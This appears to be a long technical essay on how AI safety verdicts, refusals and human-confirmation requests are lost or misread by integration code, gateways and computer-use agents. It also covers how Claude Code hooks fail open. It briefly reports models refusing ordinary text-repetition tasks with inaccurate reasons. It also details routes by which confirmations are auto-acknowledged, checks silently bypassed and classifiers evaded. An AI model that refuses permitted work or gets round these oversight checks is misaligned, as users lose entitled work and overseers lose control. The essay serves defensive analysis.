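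Much of this detail never reaches the decision, because the simplest code doesn't read it. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a frame from a war film that the service scores at 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. A film archive and a children's site could use these scores to treat the frame differently. But several of the page's code samples print only the overall flag, which is true both for this frame and for sexual content involving children. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives an example configuration in which the active line uses the overall flag and a line that would check individual categories is commented out. These are introductory samples, and nobody has measured how many products keep them unchanged. But the experiments with Stack Overflow showed that developers readily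 use the first code that works.

OpenAI lets a program request moderation scores along with a generated answer. The model still writes its answer as usual, and the answer goes through unless the program blocks it. If the program streams the text to the user, the scores arrive only after the whole text has been generated. Even code that reads every field correctly may then reach the right decision only after the user has read the answer.

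On newer Gemini models, the adjustable filters are off by default, and a filter that is off returns no ratings. A program written for an older model might take the missing ratings to mean that the content was harmless, even though no filter had examined it.

### Refusals sent as errors

Google's own interfaces treat the same event in two ways. In the older one, as Google describes it, a blocked answer comes in an ordinary response with a finish reason and a set of safety ratings. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* still describes ratings for both probability and severity on current models, including Gemini 4. The newer Interactions interface instead returns status 400, with an error like this:

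```
code:     "safety"
message:  "Request blocked due to safety violations
           (harmful content). ..."
```

Here the service removes the graded ratings before any integration code receives the result. The code "safety" does not show which category was involved, or whether the user's prompt or the model's reply triggered the filter.

Google's format gives the program little information about a refusal, but it interrupts the program, so the refusal is hard to miss. The program that showed an empty message after a Claude refusal would report a failure here. Anthropic's format retains more information but relies on developers to check for it. Google's is probably safer for an application that can only show an answer or an apology.

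An error can contain a full verdict, as Azure's does. According to Microsoft, a prompt that Azure's filter blocks produces status 400, while a blocked reply arrives as a normal response with the finish reason "content_filter", so a program needs two checks for one filter. The 400 error has a short code at the top and the details several levels down. In an example on Microsoft Tech Community, the details list hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence all as "safe", because the filter had blocked the prompt for matching a list of forbidden terms the customer had set up. A program that reads only the short code would record this prompt as harmful.

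Refusals that look like mistakes by the caller are harder to deal with. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and reran the test regularly to see how refusals changed. The models refused 1.2% to 3.9% of requests. Recognising refusals was a large part of the work, because each model refused in its own ways.

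GPT-4.1 always refused in ordinary sentences. GPT-5 sometimes did, and sometimes returned status 400 with a message beginning "Invalid prompt", a response that OpenAI's documentation did not mention. DeepSeek often returned status 400 with the message "Content Exists Risk" and the error type "invalid_request_error", although the requests were correctly formed. It refused Chinese prompts with errors, but sometimes answered English ones with an apology.

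A developer who finds "invalid_request_error" in a log will look for a bug in the request. Software that discards failed requests before calculating a refusal rate would leave out refusals reported with this error, and would make DeepSeek look more willing to discuss sensitive subjects in Chinese than it was.

Dai and colleagues had to detect refusals written in ordinary sentences by searching for phrases such as "I can't comply with". They compiled the phrases by reading each model's first set of responses. The list caught every refusal in that set but could miss later ones if a model's wording changed. The reasons given in the refusals were also unreliable. Of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in the first run, 103 cited the length of the text. When the researchers cut such texts to 19,000 characters and tried again, some requests succeeded, but others were again refused for length, even though the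 model had repeated longer texts.

These observations date from 2025, and the services may have changed since. On this evidence, a program that needs to recognise refusals from a few providers might have to check for a stop reason in one response, a finish reason in another, an error code in a third and plain prose in a fourth.

### A blocked post counted as "yes"

Researchers also write integration code, and they have to decide what a missing answer means. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares four proprietary models with three open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a post from the social network Bluesky was rude, intolerant or threatening.

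Sometimes a provider's content filter blocked the request, so the model gave no answer. Chou and colleagues counted these cases as "yes", reasoning that the filter and the experiment were both looking for harmful content. The number of blocked posts was considerable for the three models that they ran through Azure:

| Model and provider | Rude | Intolerant | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, Azure | 136 | 130 | 255 |
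| GPT-4o, Azure | 138 | 135 | 324 |
| Grok 4, Azure | 138 | 134 | 279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The study covered 3,306 posts, and across its three tests, 597 of the answers recorded for GPT-4o came from a filter rather than the model. Gemini's counts were near zero, probably because Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default from version 2.5 onwards. So the study compared three models combined with Azure's filter against one that was practically unfiltered.

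Counting a block as "yes" is defensible if the aim is to predict what a platform would experience, since a moderator that runs on Azure could sensibly treat a blocked post as suspect. It is less convincing as a measure of the models. Microsoft says Azure's filter grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so a post that describes a fight can be blocked, and counted as rude, without being rude to anyone. Counting blocks as "yes" also makes three models behind one filter appear to agree more than they do.

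The open-weight models sometimes gave no answer because they reasoned until they reached an output limit. This happened most often with gpt-oss-20b, on 60 posts. Chou and colleagues excluded these cases, but a missing answer from a proprietary model could count as a correct detection. This difference bears on the study's main question of whether open-weight models had caught up, which it answered by finding that their accuracy overlapped with that of the proprietary ones. The effect could go either way, because a block raises a model's score if the post broke the rules and lowers it if the post was innocent, and the published counts don't separate the two. Because the paper states its rule and gives the counts, readers can at least see where the uncertainty lies. If a wrapper had applied the same rule without documenting it, nobody would have known that 597 of the answers did not come from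 a model.

### Five statuses in a true-or-false field

Companies often route all traffic between their applications and the models they use through one program, called a *gateway*, which can apply the same rules to all of it. Gateways let customers add safety checks from other vendors, but the vendor's verdict must then be in a form the gateway accepts.

NeuralTrust, a security company, documents this for its own product, TrustGuard. A TrustGuard verdict has one of five statuses. From most to least restrictive, they are "block", "ask" (get a person's approval), "transform" (replace the text with a version in which sensitive data is masked), "report" and "allow". What survives depends on the host:

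| Host | What it can do with the verdict | What happens to "transform" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Azure's API gateway | Stop a request or replace its text | Works for input, not for output |
| Portkey | Read true or false | Masked text is not used |
| LiteLLM | Apply the verdict to the request as a whole | Masked text is not used |
| Kong and Apigee | Read true or false | Not supported |
| Claude Enterprise | Allow or deny the whole exchange | Not supported |
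| Claude Code, Cursor and Codex | Show a warning or make a permission decision | Becomes one of these |

In the clearest case, Portkey's, a small web service turns the status into true or false, and Portkey acts on that value. Neither value is right for a "transform" verdict, because "true" sends the customer's account numbers on unmasked and "false" blocks a request that the policy meant to allow. Even when "false" is correct, it has no effect unless the customer has also set the `deny` option to true. Similarly, an "ask" verdict has to become "allow" or "block" when nobody is present to approve the request.

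NeuralTrust sells its own gateway, which supports masking on most traffic, so it has a commercial reason to describe the limits of other gateways. In at least one case, the host gateway doesn't seem to cause the limit. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* explains how to connect an outside check to LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. The connecting function can return altered text for LiteLLM to send on, so LiteLLM could apparently send the masked version, but NeuralTrust's integration doesn't use this option.

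In n8n, a tool for building automated workflows by connecting boxes on a screen, TrustGuard's verdict only selects one of several exits, and the customer decides where each exit leads. A customer who connects the "block" exit back to the agent, perhaps to let it finish its task, allows everything TrustGuard blocks, without writing code.

### How LiteLLM reports a block

LiteLLM's sample for developers who want to add their own check is short. Without the surrounding syntax, its decision is:

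```
if result.action is "BLOCK":
    raise an error
return text
```

This has the same structure as the e-mail agent's test for "deny", so if the checking service returns "REDACT", a misspelt action or no action, the gateway sends the original text to the model.

If the action is "BLOCK", the application that made the request receives an error with the code 500 and the type "None". The reason appears only in a sentence such as "Content blocked: Policy violation". A code of 500 normally means that a server has failed, and trying again later often works. An application with ordinary retry logic may therefore keep resubmitting the blocked request while its operators investigate an outage that never happened. These errors look like a fault in the gateway, just as DeepSeek's refusals looked like a bug in the caller's code, and neither is labeled as a decision.

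LiteLLM can also inspect the tool calls that a model proposes. A check can change a call's arguments or delete the call only if the developer has turned on the `guardrail_handles_tool_calls` setting. Otherwise, LiteLLM still passes the calls to the check but ignores any changes it returns. With the setting off in the example of the customer's file, a check could remove the account numbers from the e-mail, return the cleaned version and finish normally, and the agent would still send the original.

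With the setting on, a deletion can also mislead by making the agent's work look finished. When a check deletes every tool call in a response, LiteLLM changes the finish reason from "tool_calls" to "stop", or from "tool_use" to "end_turn" in Anthropic's format. It has to, because the application would otherwise look for a tool call that no longer exists. But a model also returns "end_turn" when it has finished its work, so the agent may close the task as complete and leave the user believing that the e-mail went out. LiteLLM lets the check add a sentence explaining that policy blocked some calls, which would help a person reading the reply, but a program that looks only at the finish reason would still treat the response as a normal ending.

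### A refusal scored as a failure

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, develops Inspect, a framework for testing AI models. Inspect works with many providers and uses the same terms for all of them. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that a refusal from a Claude model appears in Inspect with the stop reason "content_filter" instead of "refusal", and that the original category and explanation remain available in `stop_details`. The renaming therefore loses very little information. Code written to recognise a filtered reply from Azure, which uses the same name, would also recognise a Claude refusal.

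Inspect loses the information about refusals later, when it scores the test. By default, it treats a refusal like any other output, so the task usually gets zero, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model declined or tried and failed. Evaluators test hacking skills to find out how dangerous a model might be, and a few dozen refusals in such a test would make the model look less capable than it is.

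Developers can turn on an option, `fail_on_refusal`, that raises an error instead. But with the default settings, the first such error stops the entire test. If an outside agent program runs inside Inspect and catches every kind of error around its model calls, as much code does, it will catch this one too, and the refusal will be lost again.

UK AISI states that when a fallback model has answered, the response also omits the category of the original refusal. Anthropic's current documentation shows the category inside the handover block, which the June version of the format lacked, so the two may be describing different versions of the interface. Anthropic bills refusals in some categories and not in others. Without the category, Inspect leaves these refusals out of its cost estimate, which is then too low. A spending limit based on that estimate would allow more spending than the user intended.

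### The case for a common format

A common format is useful because providers report refusals in so many ways. A developer who supports four providers directly must write and test four sets of checks, and revise them whenever a provider changes its interface. A wrapper's maintainers can do this once for all its users. Developers who connect to each provider themselves don't necessarily keep more detail, either, since they may easily miss one form of refusal and treat it as an answer.

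How much information a common format loses depends on what it standardizes. Using a single name for "the provider withheld its answer" is fairly safe as long as the original details stay attached, because the meaning is much the same whether the provider reported a stop reason, a finish reason or an error. Inspect's renaming works for this reason.

Scores on the same scale can mean different things. Dividing Azure's severity by its maximum would put it on the same scale of 0 to 1 as OpenAI's scores, but level 4 out of 7 would become 0.57, which is not a probability. On the shorter scale that developers can also request from Azure, the same content is level 4 out of 6, or 0.67, so a threshold of 0.6 would block it there but allow it on the longer scale. Mozilla.ai's wrapper library gives Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label a 0.5 that is only a rank, while a 0.5 from the service covered on the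 library's page *OpenAI Moderation* is meant as a probability, so a developer who switches from one to the other can't keep the old threshold.

A wrapper can reduce this danger by keeping the provider's original response next to the common fields, as Inspect and Mozilla.ai do with the details they preserve. Code that reads those details depends on a particular provider again, which partly defeats the purpose of a wrapper, and many developers will never look at them. But an application that needs the severity level or the refusal category can still get it. If a gateway accepts only true or false, later code can't recover the masked text because it never receives it.

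## What happens when the answer is "ask a person first"?

Code can carry out "allow" or "block" on its own. A confirmation request takes more work, because the code has to hold the action, show it to a person, wait for a reply and follow it. Some services also expect an acknowledgement afterwards. Agents that operate a computer are useful for studying how this goes wrong, because the companies behind them publish both the request format and sample code for handling it.

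### A click that needs approval

Such an agent works in a loop. The application sends the model a picture of the screen, the model proposes an action such as a mouse click, and the application performs it and sends a new picture. Google's *Computer use* documents this loop for Gemini models. A proposed action may carry a `safety_decision`, which can allow the action, block it or require the user's confirmation. Google's example looks roughly like this:

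```
click:
  x: 60
  y: 100
  safety_decision:
    decision:    "require_confirmation"
    explanation: "Must check check-box"
```

The application should ask the user. If the user agrees, the application performs the click and includes a `safety_acknowledgement` in the result it returns. Google's policies cover seven kinds of action, including payments, new accounts, legal agreements and sending messages, so an agent that e-mailed the customer's file through a web page could trigger one of them. Developers can switch some policies off, but Google warns that confirmation requests may still arrive and tells developers to handle them in every application.

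The acknowledgement reaches Google with the screenshot taken after the click. Google can refuse to continue if the acknowledgement is missing, but by then the click has happened. Google also can't tell whether a person gave the acknowledgement or the code supplied it without asking anyone.

### Google's own samples

Google's page builds a working program piece by piece. The function that performs the actions comes down to this:

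```
for each proposed action:
    print its name and purpose
    perform it
    record the result
```

The function reads the click's coordinates but ignores the verdict next to them. It would perform an action that needs confirmation like any other, and would also perform a blocked action if one arrived in this form. Google then combines the pieces into a complete loop, which still doesn't check the verdict.

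The check appears much further down the page, as a separate addition:

```
function get_safety_confirmation(safety_decision):
    print "Safety confirmation required: ..."
    return "CONTINUE"       # Or TERMINATE

if the action has a safety_decision:
    if get_safety_confirmation(...) is "TERMINATE":
        stop
    safety_acknowledgement = true
```

A comment in the original says the first function prompts the user, but the function only prints one line and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. An experienced programmer will probably recognise this as a placeholder, but a hurried one who pastes it in gets a program that runs, displays a reassuring message and sends Google confirmations that no user gave. The addition also checks only whether a `safety_decision` exists, so it would acknowledge "blocked" just as it does "require_confirmation".

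Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* contains a second Google sample, which does wait for an answer, repeating its question until the user types yes or no. It also notes that the terms of service forbid developers to bypass human confirmation. But the code has two other faults. First, it stores the acknowledgement in a variable that the later code never uses, so the reply contains only the page's address and a screenshot, despite a comment that reads "Include safety acknowledgement". Second, if the user types no, the program prints "Terminating agent loop" but exits only the inner loop, which goes through the current batch of actions. The outer loop continues without telling the model that the user declined. Parts of the sample are left for the developer to fill in, so a careful developer might repair both faults.

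The example request on the same page shows a subtler loss, in which a request for the user to take over becomes a request for permission. The agent has reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep robots out, and the user is asked in the explanation to complete it. But the sample code lets the user answer only yes or no, and after a yes the agent clicks the "I'm not a robot" box itself.

### OpenAI's pending checks

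OpenAI's equivalent is a list called `pending_safety_checks`, which it can send with a proposed action. The application sends the same checks back under `acknowledged_safety_checks`, again with the screenshot taken after the action. If the application leaves them out, the service returns a status 400 error.

Some developers first learn of the checks from that error. In the OpenAI forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer whose agent was operating Windows asked how to stop the error or have the model ignore it and continue. The developer then received a check with the code "malicious_instructions". In its message, OpenAI warned that it had detected instructions that might make the application do something malicious or unauthorized, and asked for an acknowledgement "if you'd like to proceed". The developer wanted to know how to give one. The message doesn't make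 clear whether "you" is the developer or the person using the product. If code acknowledges the check automatically, the developer makes the decision instead of the user.

Steel, which provides cloud browsers for agents, publishes starter projects for OpenAI's models in four programming languages. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* explains that all four acknowledge every pending safety check by default, and warns for each version that production use or real accounts call for more care. In the TypeScript and Python versions, a developer can turn this setting off, and a pending check then raises an error. The setting can therefore only allow or block, and a developer who wants the agent to ask a person first has to write that code.

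Steel also describes an action as having no effect until the application acknowledges its checks. But in the starters, the program performs the click and takes a screenshot before sending the acknowledgement and screenshot together. Withholding the acknowledgement would stall the conversation with the model, but it would not recall a message the agent had already sent.

OpenAI now provides library code that runs the loop for the developer. Its introductory sample stops at a pending check, and OpenAI advises adding a callback for human approval only when the application can handle one. This is a better default than Steel's because a developer who forgets about confirmation will notice when the task stalls. Another sample on the page has a callback named `confirm` that returns true without human input. This is harmless because it approves only two operations on an invented form, typing the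 name Mira and clicking one button. If a developer kept the name but made the callback return true for everything, it would do the same thing as Google's placeholder.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a different method, in which the model writes a short program and the application runs it. The application is then responsible for the permission rules. OpenAI's sample for this method prints the program and runs it only if the user types "yes". Anything else counts as a refusal, and the model receives the message "The user declined this execution." OpenAI's sample handles refusals much better than Google Cloud's does. However, the user has to read code to know what they are approving, and one "yes" approves every click in the program. OpenAI presents the confirmation prompt as a conservative demonstration, and wants production systems to enforce rules on individual actions inside the environment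 where the program runs.

### Questions in plain prose

A model can also ask for confirmation in an ordinary sentence. Developers in another forum thread, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present*, describe receiving such questions with an empty list of checks and no proposed action. One of them solved the problem by instructing the model: "Never ask for confirmation. Proceed till you complete the given task." The instruction also removes the question for every later action, however risky.

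Google offers a long instruction that tells the model to fill in a form or write a message, then stop and ask in prose before clicking "Send". But the sample loop on the same page treats any response without an action as the end of the task. If a developer combined the two, the program would print "Agent finished:" followed by the model's question, and then close the browser, perhaps with the unsent draft in it. The confirmation request would therefore block the action, and the only sign of this would be a message suggesting that the task had succeeded.

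### When a real "yes" gets lost

The opposite fault also occurs, where a person approves an action but the software loses the approval. In *ComputerUseToolset*, issue 97 of Google's computer-use-preview repository, anant-acog reported using Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, to fetch information from a company's website. A dialog asked for confirmation of a click, and anant-acog chose "Yes". ADK left the acknowledgement out of its next message, so Gemini's interface returned status 400 with an error saying that the safety decision "must be acknowledged". anant-acog was using ADK's own loop and dialog, so the fault was not in custom integration code.

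Even if a developer adds a proper prompt, Google's main sample could also lose the user's approval. After each click, the program waits up to five seconds for the page to load. If the page takes longer, the error handler replaces the entire result, including any stored acknowledgement, with an error message. Google would then receive only the error, even though the user had approved the click and it had gone through.

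Users have reported similar trouble in finished products. According to *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a tool that deletes a zone from a map works on the web and on iPhones, where ChatGPT shows a confirmation dialog, but on Android the call never reaches the tool's server. In a thread titled *Bug* on Google's developer forum, a user of a coding tool reported that clicking the approval button worked but its keyboard shortcut produced an error. These are single reports, so they don't show how common such failures are. Such failures do give developers a reason to switch confirmation off, much as HttpClient's rejection of valid certificates gave them a reason to switch off certificate checks.

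### What people do with a browser's warning

Even if the prompt appears and the reply gets back intact, whether that prevents harm depends on the person. OpenAI's guidance tells agents to hand control to the user when they encounter a browser's warning about an unsafe connection. Researchers have already measured, on a very large scale, how users respond to those warnings.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. A user "clicks through" by continuing to the site anyway. The approximate rates were:

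| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware or phishing | 10% | 25% |
| Problem with the certificate | 33% | 70% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, so users don't ignore every security warning. They ignored certificate warnings more often in both browsers. Many of these warnings come from badly configured websites rather than attackers, so users have often continued without anything bad happening. The difference between the browsers is harder to explain because their users and warnings both differed. Firefox could also save a user's exception for a site, so that user didn't see the same warning again.

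Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that people would understand and obey it. In a field experiment, nearly 30% more of all users stayed safe, which the researchers credited to a design that steers people towards the safe choice. Comprehension remained poor, and the researchers said they had failed at that goal.

An agent's confirmation dialog could use the same technique by making "no" the easy answer. But a user who refuses may lose the task they asked the agent to do, while a browser user who turns back usually loses only one web page. Steering users also works best when designers know which answer is right. A service requests confirmation because it can't determine the right answer, so it matters more here if users don't understand the request.

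### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents have made such prompts routine. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. The more recent figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is 97%.

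Neither number shows that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and someone who never looks approves 100%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some of what they are shown. But people can reject a plan because they want the work done differently, without thinking it unsafe.

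A planted danger is a much better test. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command (approving it ran nothing harmful). The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

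| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, people caught six, or about 5%. Putting a person behind the classifier would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called *approval fatigue*, and the PyCrypto experiment couldn't measure it.

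These figures come from the company that sells the classifier and profits when its agent runs longer without interruption. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and a developer protecting a live database might look more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obvious. The rate for working developers could be well above 13.6% and still be poor.

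In the earlier cost example, asking a person about the middle group of requests was worse than blocking them if that person caught less than 65% of the harm. At 13.6%, asking about those 900 requests would cost 8,676 instead of 1,800, compared with 4,050 for blocking them all and 9,000 for allowing them all. With a reviewer like this, replacing "ask" with "block" improves the policy, and replacing it with "allow" makes it only slightly worse.

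Many users have turned off some or all of these prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`, which is close to allowing everything, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned prompts off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

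### Fewer questions and a shorter reach

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The classifier is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user, who is the weaker reviewer, then has to decide just when something may be wrong, although a person who has seen few prompts that day is probably at their most attentive.

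Auto mode also ignores the very broad rules users have written, such as the one for Python, so that a "don't ask again" from months ago doesn't bypass the classifier. It blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user approves them. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used it for different work, another model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened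 it.

Another response is to limit what the agent can do, so that fewer actions need a verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, as safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability. OpenAI's introductory sample limits the agent to screenshots and left clicks on one control, and refuses everything else. It also rechecks the control's position immediately before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval. Google's samples don't recheck the position, so a user could approve a click on a button at (60, 100) and the program could click whatever had since moved there.

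If the company in the e-mail example let its agent write only to internal addresses, no one would have to approve outside recipients. But the agent could no longer send legitimate messages to outside partners, so limits can't replace every request for approval.

### When to keep the question

It is worth asking a person when they know something that the check can't find out. A tired developer reading a command that deletes a folder can learn little more from it than a classifier can. But the customer's account manager may know that the outside address belongs to an auditor the company hired last week, which is information the policy service doesn't have. If the action also can't be undone, asking is worth a minute of that person's time.

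The prompts also have to be rare. OpenAI's guidance sorts actions into three levels. The user must personally take the final step of changing a password. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. It can log in to a site or rename files without asking again if the user's original request clearly allowed it. This reserves the user's attention for the actions most likely to hurt someone, and a request such as "tidy up these file names" doesn't produce 200 dialogs.

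Google and OpenAI both want the agent to do the safe work first and ask just before the risky step, but they differ on which step is risky. Google's suggested instruction lets the agent type a whole message and stop before "Send". OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, since a web page can transmit what someone types before they press any button. OpenAI's rule is safer for a file with account numbers, but the user has to approve the message before seeing it in its final place.

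A useful prompt shows the user what data will go to whom and why, as OpenAI recommends. "Must check check-box" gives none of this information. For the customer's file, the application could show the recipient's address and the redacted attachment, and send exactly that version if the user agrees. If the user declines, OpenAI expects the application to tell the model which actions ran and which didn't before it continues. Otherwise the model may propose the same e-mail again.

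When an agent runs overnight, "ask" should mean holding the action until morning. The company should use confirmation requests only where that delay is acceptable, and give the policy service a firm rule to apply everywhere else. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* divides his work similarly. He lets auto mode handle all of his own coding, but approves each step himself when he uses the agent to review other people's code.

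## What happens when the safety check itself breaks?

Holding an e-mail until morning works only if the policy service is running. If the service is down when the agent tries to send the customer's file, the integration code may get a timeout, an error, or a reply it can't parse instead of a verdict.

The code therefore has to distinguish three outcomes: the check allowed the e-mail, denied it, or gave no answer. Code that treats a missing answer as a denial will stop the e-mail, but may still get the next step wrong. After a denial, retrying is pointless and the user has to change the message. After a timeout, retrying makes sense, the user only has to wait, and someone needs to be told that the service is down.

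### What each choice costs

Failing closed makes the product's availability depend on the check. A policy service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If every action has to pass five such services, and they fail independently, the agent can't act for about 3.6 hours a month.

Failing open can be the cheaper choice. Take the 10,000 requests from the earlier cost example, where allowing a harmful request costs 100 and blocking a harmless one costs 5. About 179 of them are harmful. With the check working, the best policy costs 2,800. If the check fails for all 10,000, the company can no longer tell the three groups apart and has to treat every request alike:

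| Response to the outage | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| Let everything through | 17,900 |
| Block everything | 49,105 |
| Ask a person who catches 90% of the harm | 11,790 |
| Ask a person who catches 13.6% of the harm | 25,466 |
| Hold everything, then check it (a delay costs 1 per harmless request) | 12,621 |

Blocking is the worst option here because most of the traffic is harmless. Asking a reviewer looks good only if the reviewer stays alert through 10,000 questions. If the reviewer's catch rate is the same as that of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, asking is worse than letting everything through.

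All this assumes the outage happens by chance. If attackers can cause or notice it, they will send their requests while it lasts. A little over 300 extra harmful requests would make letting everything through worse than blocking everything.

### A check that attackers could switch off

Web browsers faced this problem with certificates. A certificate authority sometimes has to *revoke* a certificate before it expires, for example because someone has stolen the website's key. Browsers used to check for this by asking the authority's server when they connected to a site. If no answer came, a browser could either reject the certificate or accept it, and browsers chose to accept it. The usual names for these options, which Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, gives on his blog, ImperialViolet (2014), are *hard-fail* for rejecting the certificate and *soft-fail* for accepting it.

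They had good reasons, which Langley sets out in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Hotel and airport networks often block all traffic until the user has signed in on a web page. If that page uses a certificate, the browser can't reach the authority to check it, so with hard-fail the user could never sign in. An authority's server can also go down, and hard-fail would then cut off every site that relied on it.

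But to use a stolen certificate, an attacker has to get between the user and the real site, and from there can usually also block the browser's revocation check with the authority. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it works only when nobody is attacking. He allows an exception for an attacker close to the website's server, who may be unable to block users' checks but can probably get new certificates issued for the site and so doesn't need a stolen one.

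The check was also slow, taking about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average when it succeeded, and it revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting. Langley concluded that Chrome should stop making the check.

The software company GRC disagreed. Its *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* recommends Firefox's optional hard-fail setting and reports that the company has used it since it first appeared without a single problem. One company's experience can't show how often hard-fail would lock out hundreds of millions of users on unreliable networks. A better argument for keeping the checks is that some browsers could download an authority's whole list of revoked certificates, so a user who had fetched the list at home would still be protected on a hostile network. But Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* reports that Chrome downloaded such lists only for certificates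 that offered no other method, which were just over 4% of the valid ones.

Chrome's replacement extended the idea of a stored list. Google collected revocations and sent them to every copy of Chrome through its update system, so the browser could check a certificate without contacting a server. An attacker can block updates too, but has to block them continuously from the moment of the revocation, not just during the attack.

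The weakness of this design was its coverage. To keep the list small, Google wanted to include only the revocations that mattered for security, not the many that authorities make for administrative reasons. Langley later acknowledged on ImperialViolet (2014) that authorities had mostly not separated the two kinds. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015) found that Chrome's list held only 0.35% of all revocations. Since Google left most of them out on purpose, the figure doesn't show what share of the dangerous ones the list missed. Firefox has since adopted CRLite, which compresses revocations from all the major authorities into a file small enough to send to every user.

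### Errors that nobody planned for

Browser makers deliberately chose to fail open. In many programs, what happens depends on whatever error-handling code a developer happened to write, and that code is often poor. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92% of those, the software had correctly detected and signalled a smaller error, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing.

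About a third of the catastrophic failures came from trivial mistakes, such as an error handler that was empty or contained only a note to finish it later. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed 58% of all the catastrophic failures. The figures cover only catastrophic failures in databases and similar systems, not safety checks, so they don't show how often developers mishandle errors in general, or how often they mishandle a policy service that doesn't respond.

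### Exit codes in Claude Code

Claude Code lets users add *hooks*, scripts that run at set points in the agent's work. A hook that runs just before a tool call can inspect the call and stop it. When the script ends, it returns a number called an exit code. By long convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, usually 1. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the numbers a different meaning:

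| What the hook does | What happens to the tool call |
| --- | --- |
| Exits with 0 and prints no decision | Goes on to the usual permission rules |
| Exits with 2 | Blocked |
| Exits with 1 or another number, and prints no valid decision | Goes on to the usual permission rules, with an error notice |
| Runs past its time limit (10 minutes by default) | Goes on to the usual permission rules |

When a Python script crashes, it exits with code 1, which lets the call through. A mistyped file name also lets the call through, because the hook never starts. The usual permission rules may still stop the call or ask the user, but the company's own policy has no effect.

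Hooks can also send the question to a web service, where the problem is worse because a call can go ahead even after the service has clearly refused it. A developer might have the service reply with status 403, the standard web code for "forbidden", but Claude Code treats every status outside the 200s as an error and lets the call go ahead. It does the same if the service replies with status 200 and the single word "deny", because the decision has to be in a particular format.

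Failing open is easier to defend as a default because many hooks tidy up code or show desktop notifications, and a broken notification script shouldn't stop someone's work. The problem is that the same default applies to a policy check.

According to its changelog, Anthropic (2026) added a setting called `onFailure` on 8 October 2026. Setting it to "block" stops the action when a hook can't start, times out, returns an unexpected exit code or prints an unreadable decision. On 3 November, Anthropic extended the setting to hooks that developers write as functions in their own programs. It has also made some failures block by default. Since 14 October, Claude Code refuses an action if a plugin's hook function can't return its answer. Since 6 November, in some configurations with telemetry turned off, if Anthropic's server can't check a call, auto mode asks the user about it or denies it. Previously,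 auto mode fell back on a classifier built into the program.

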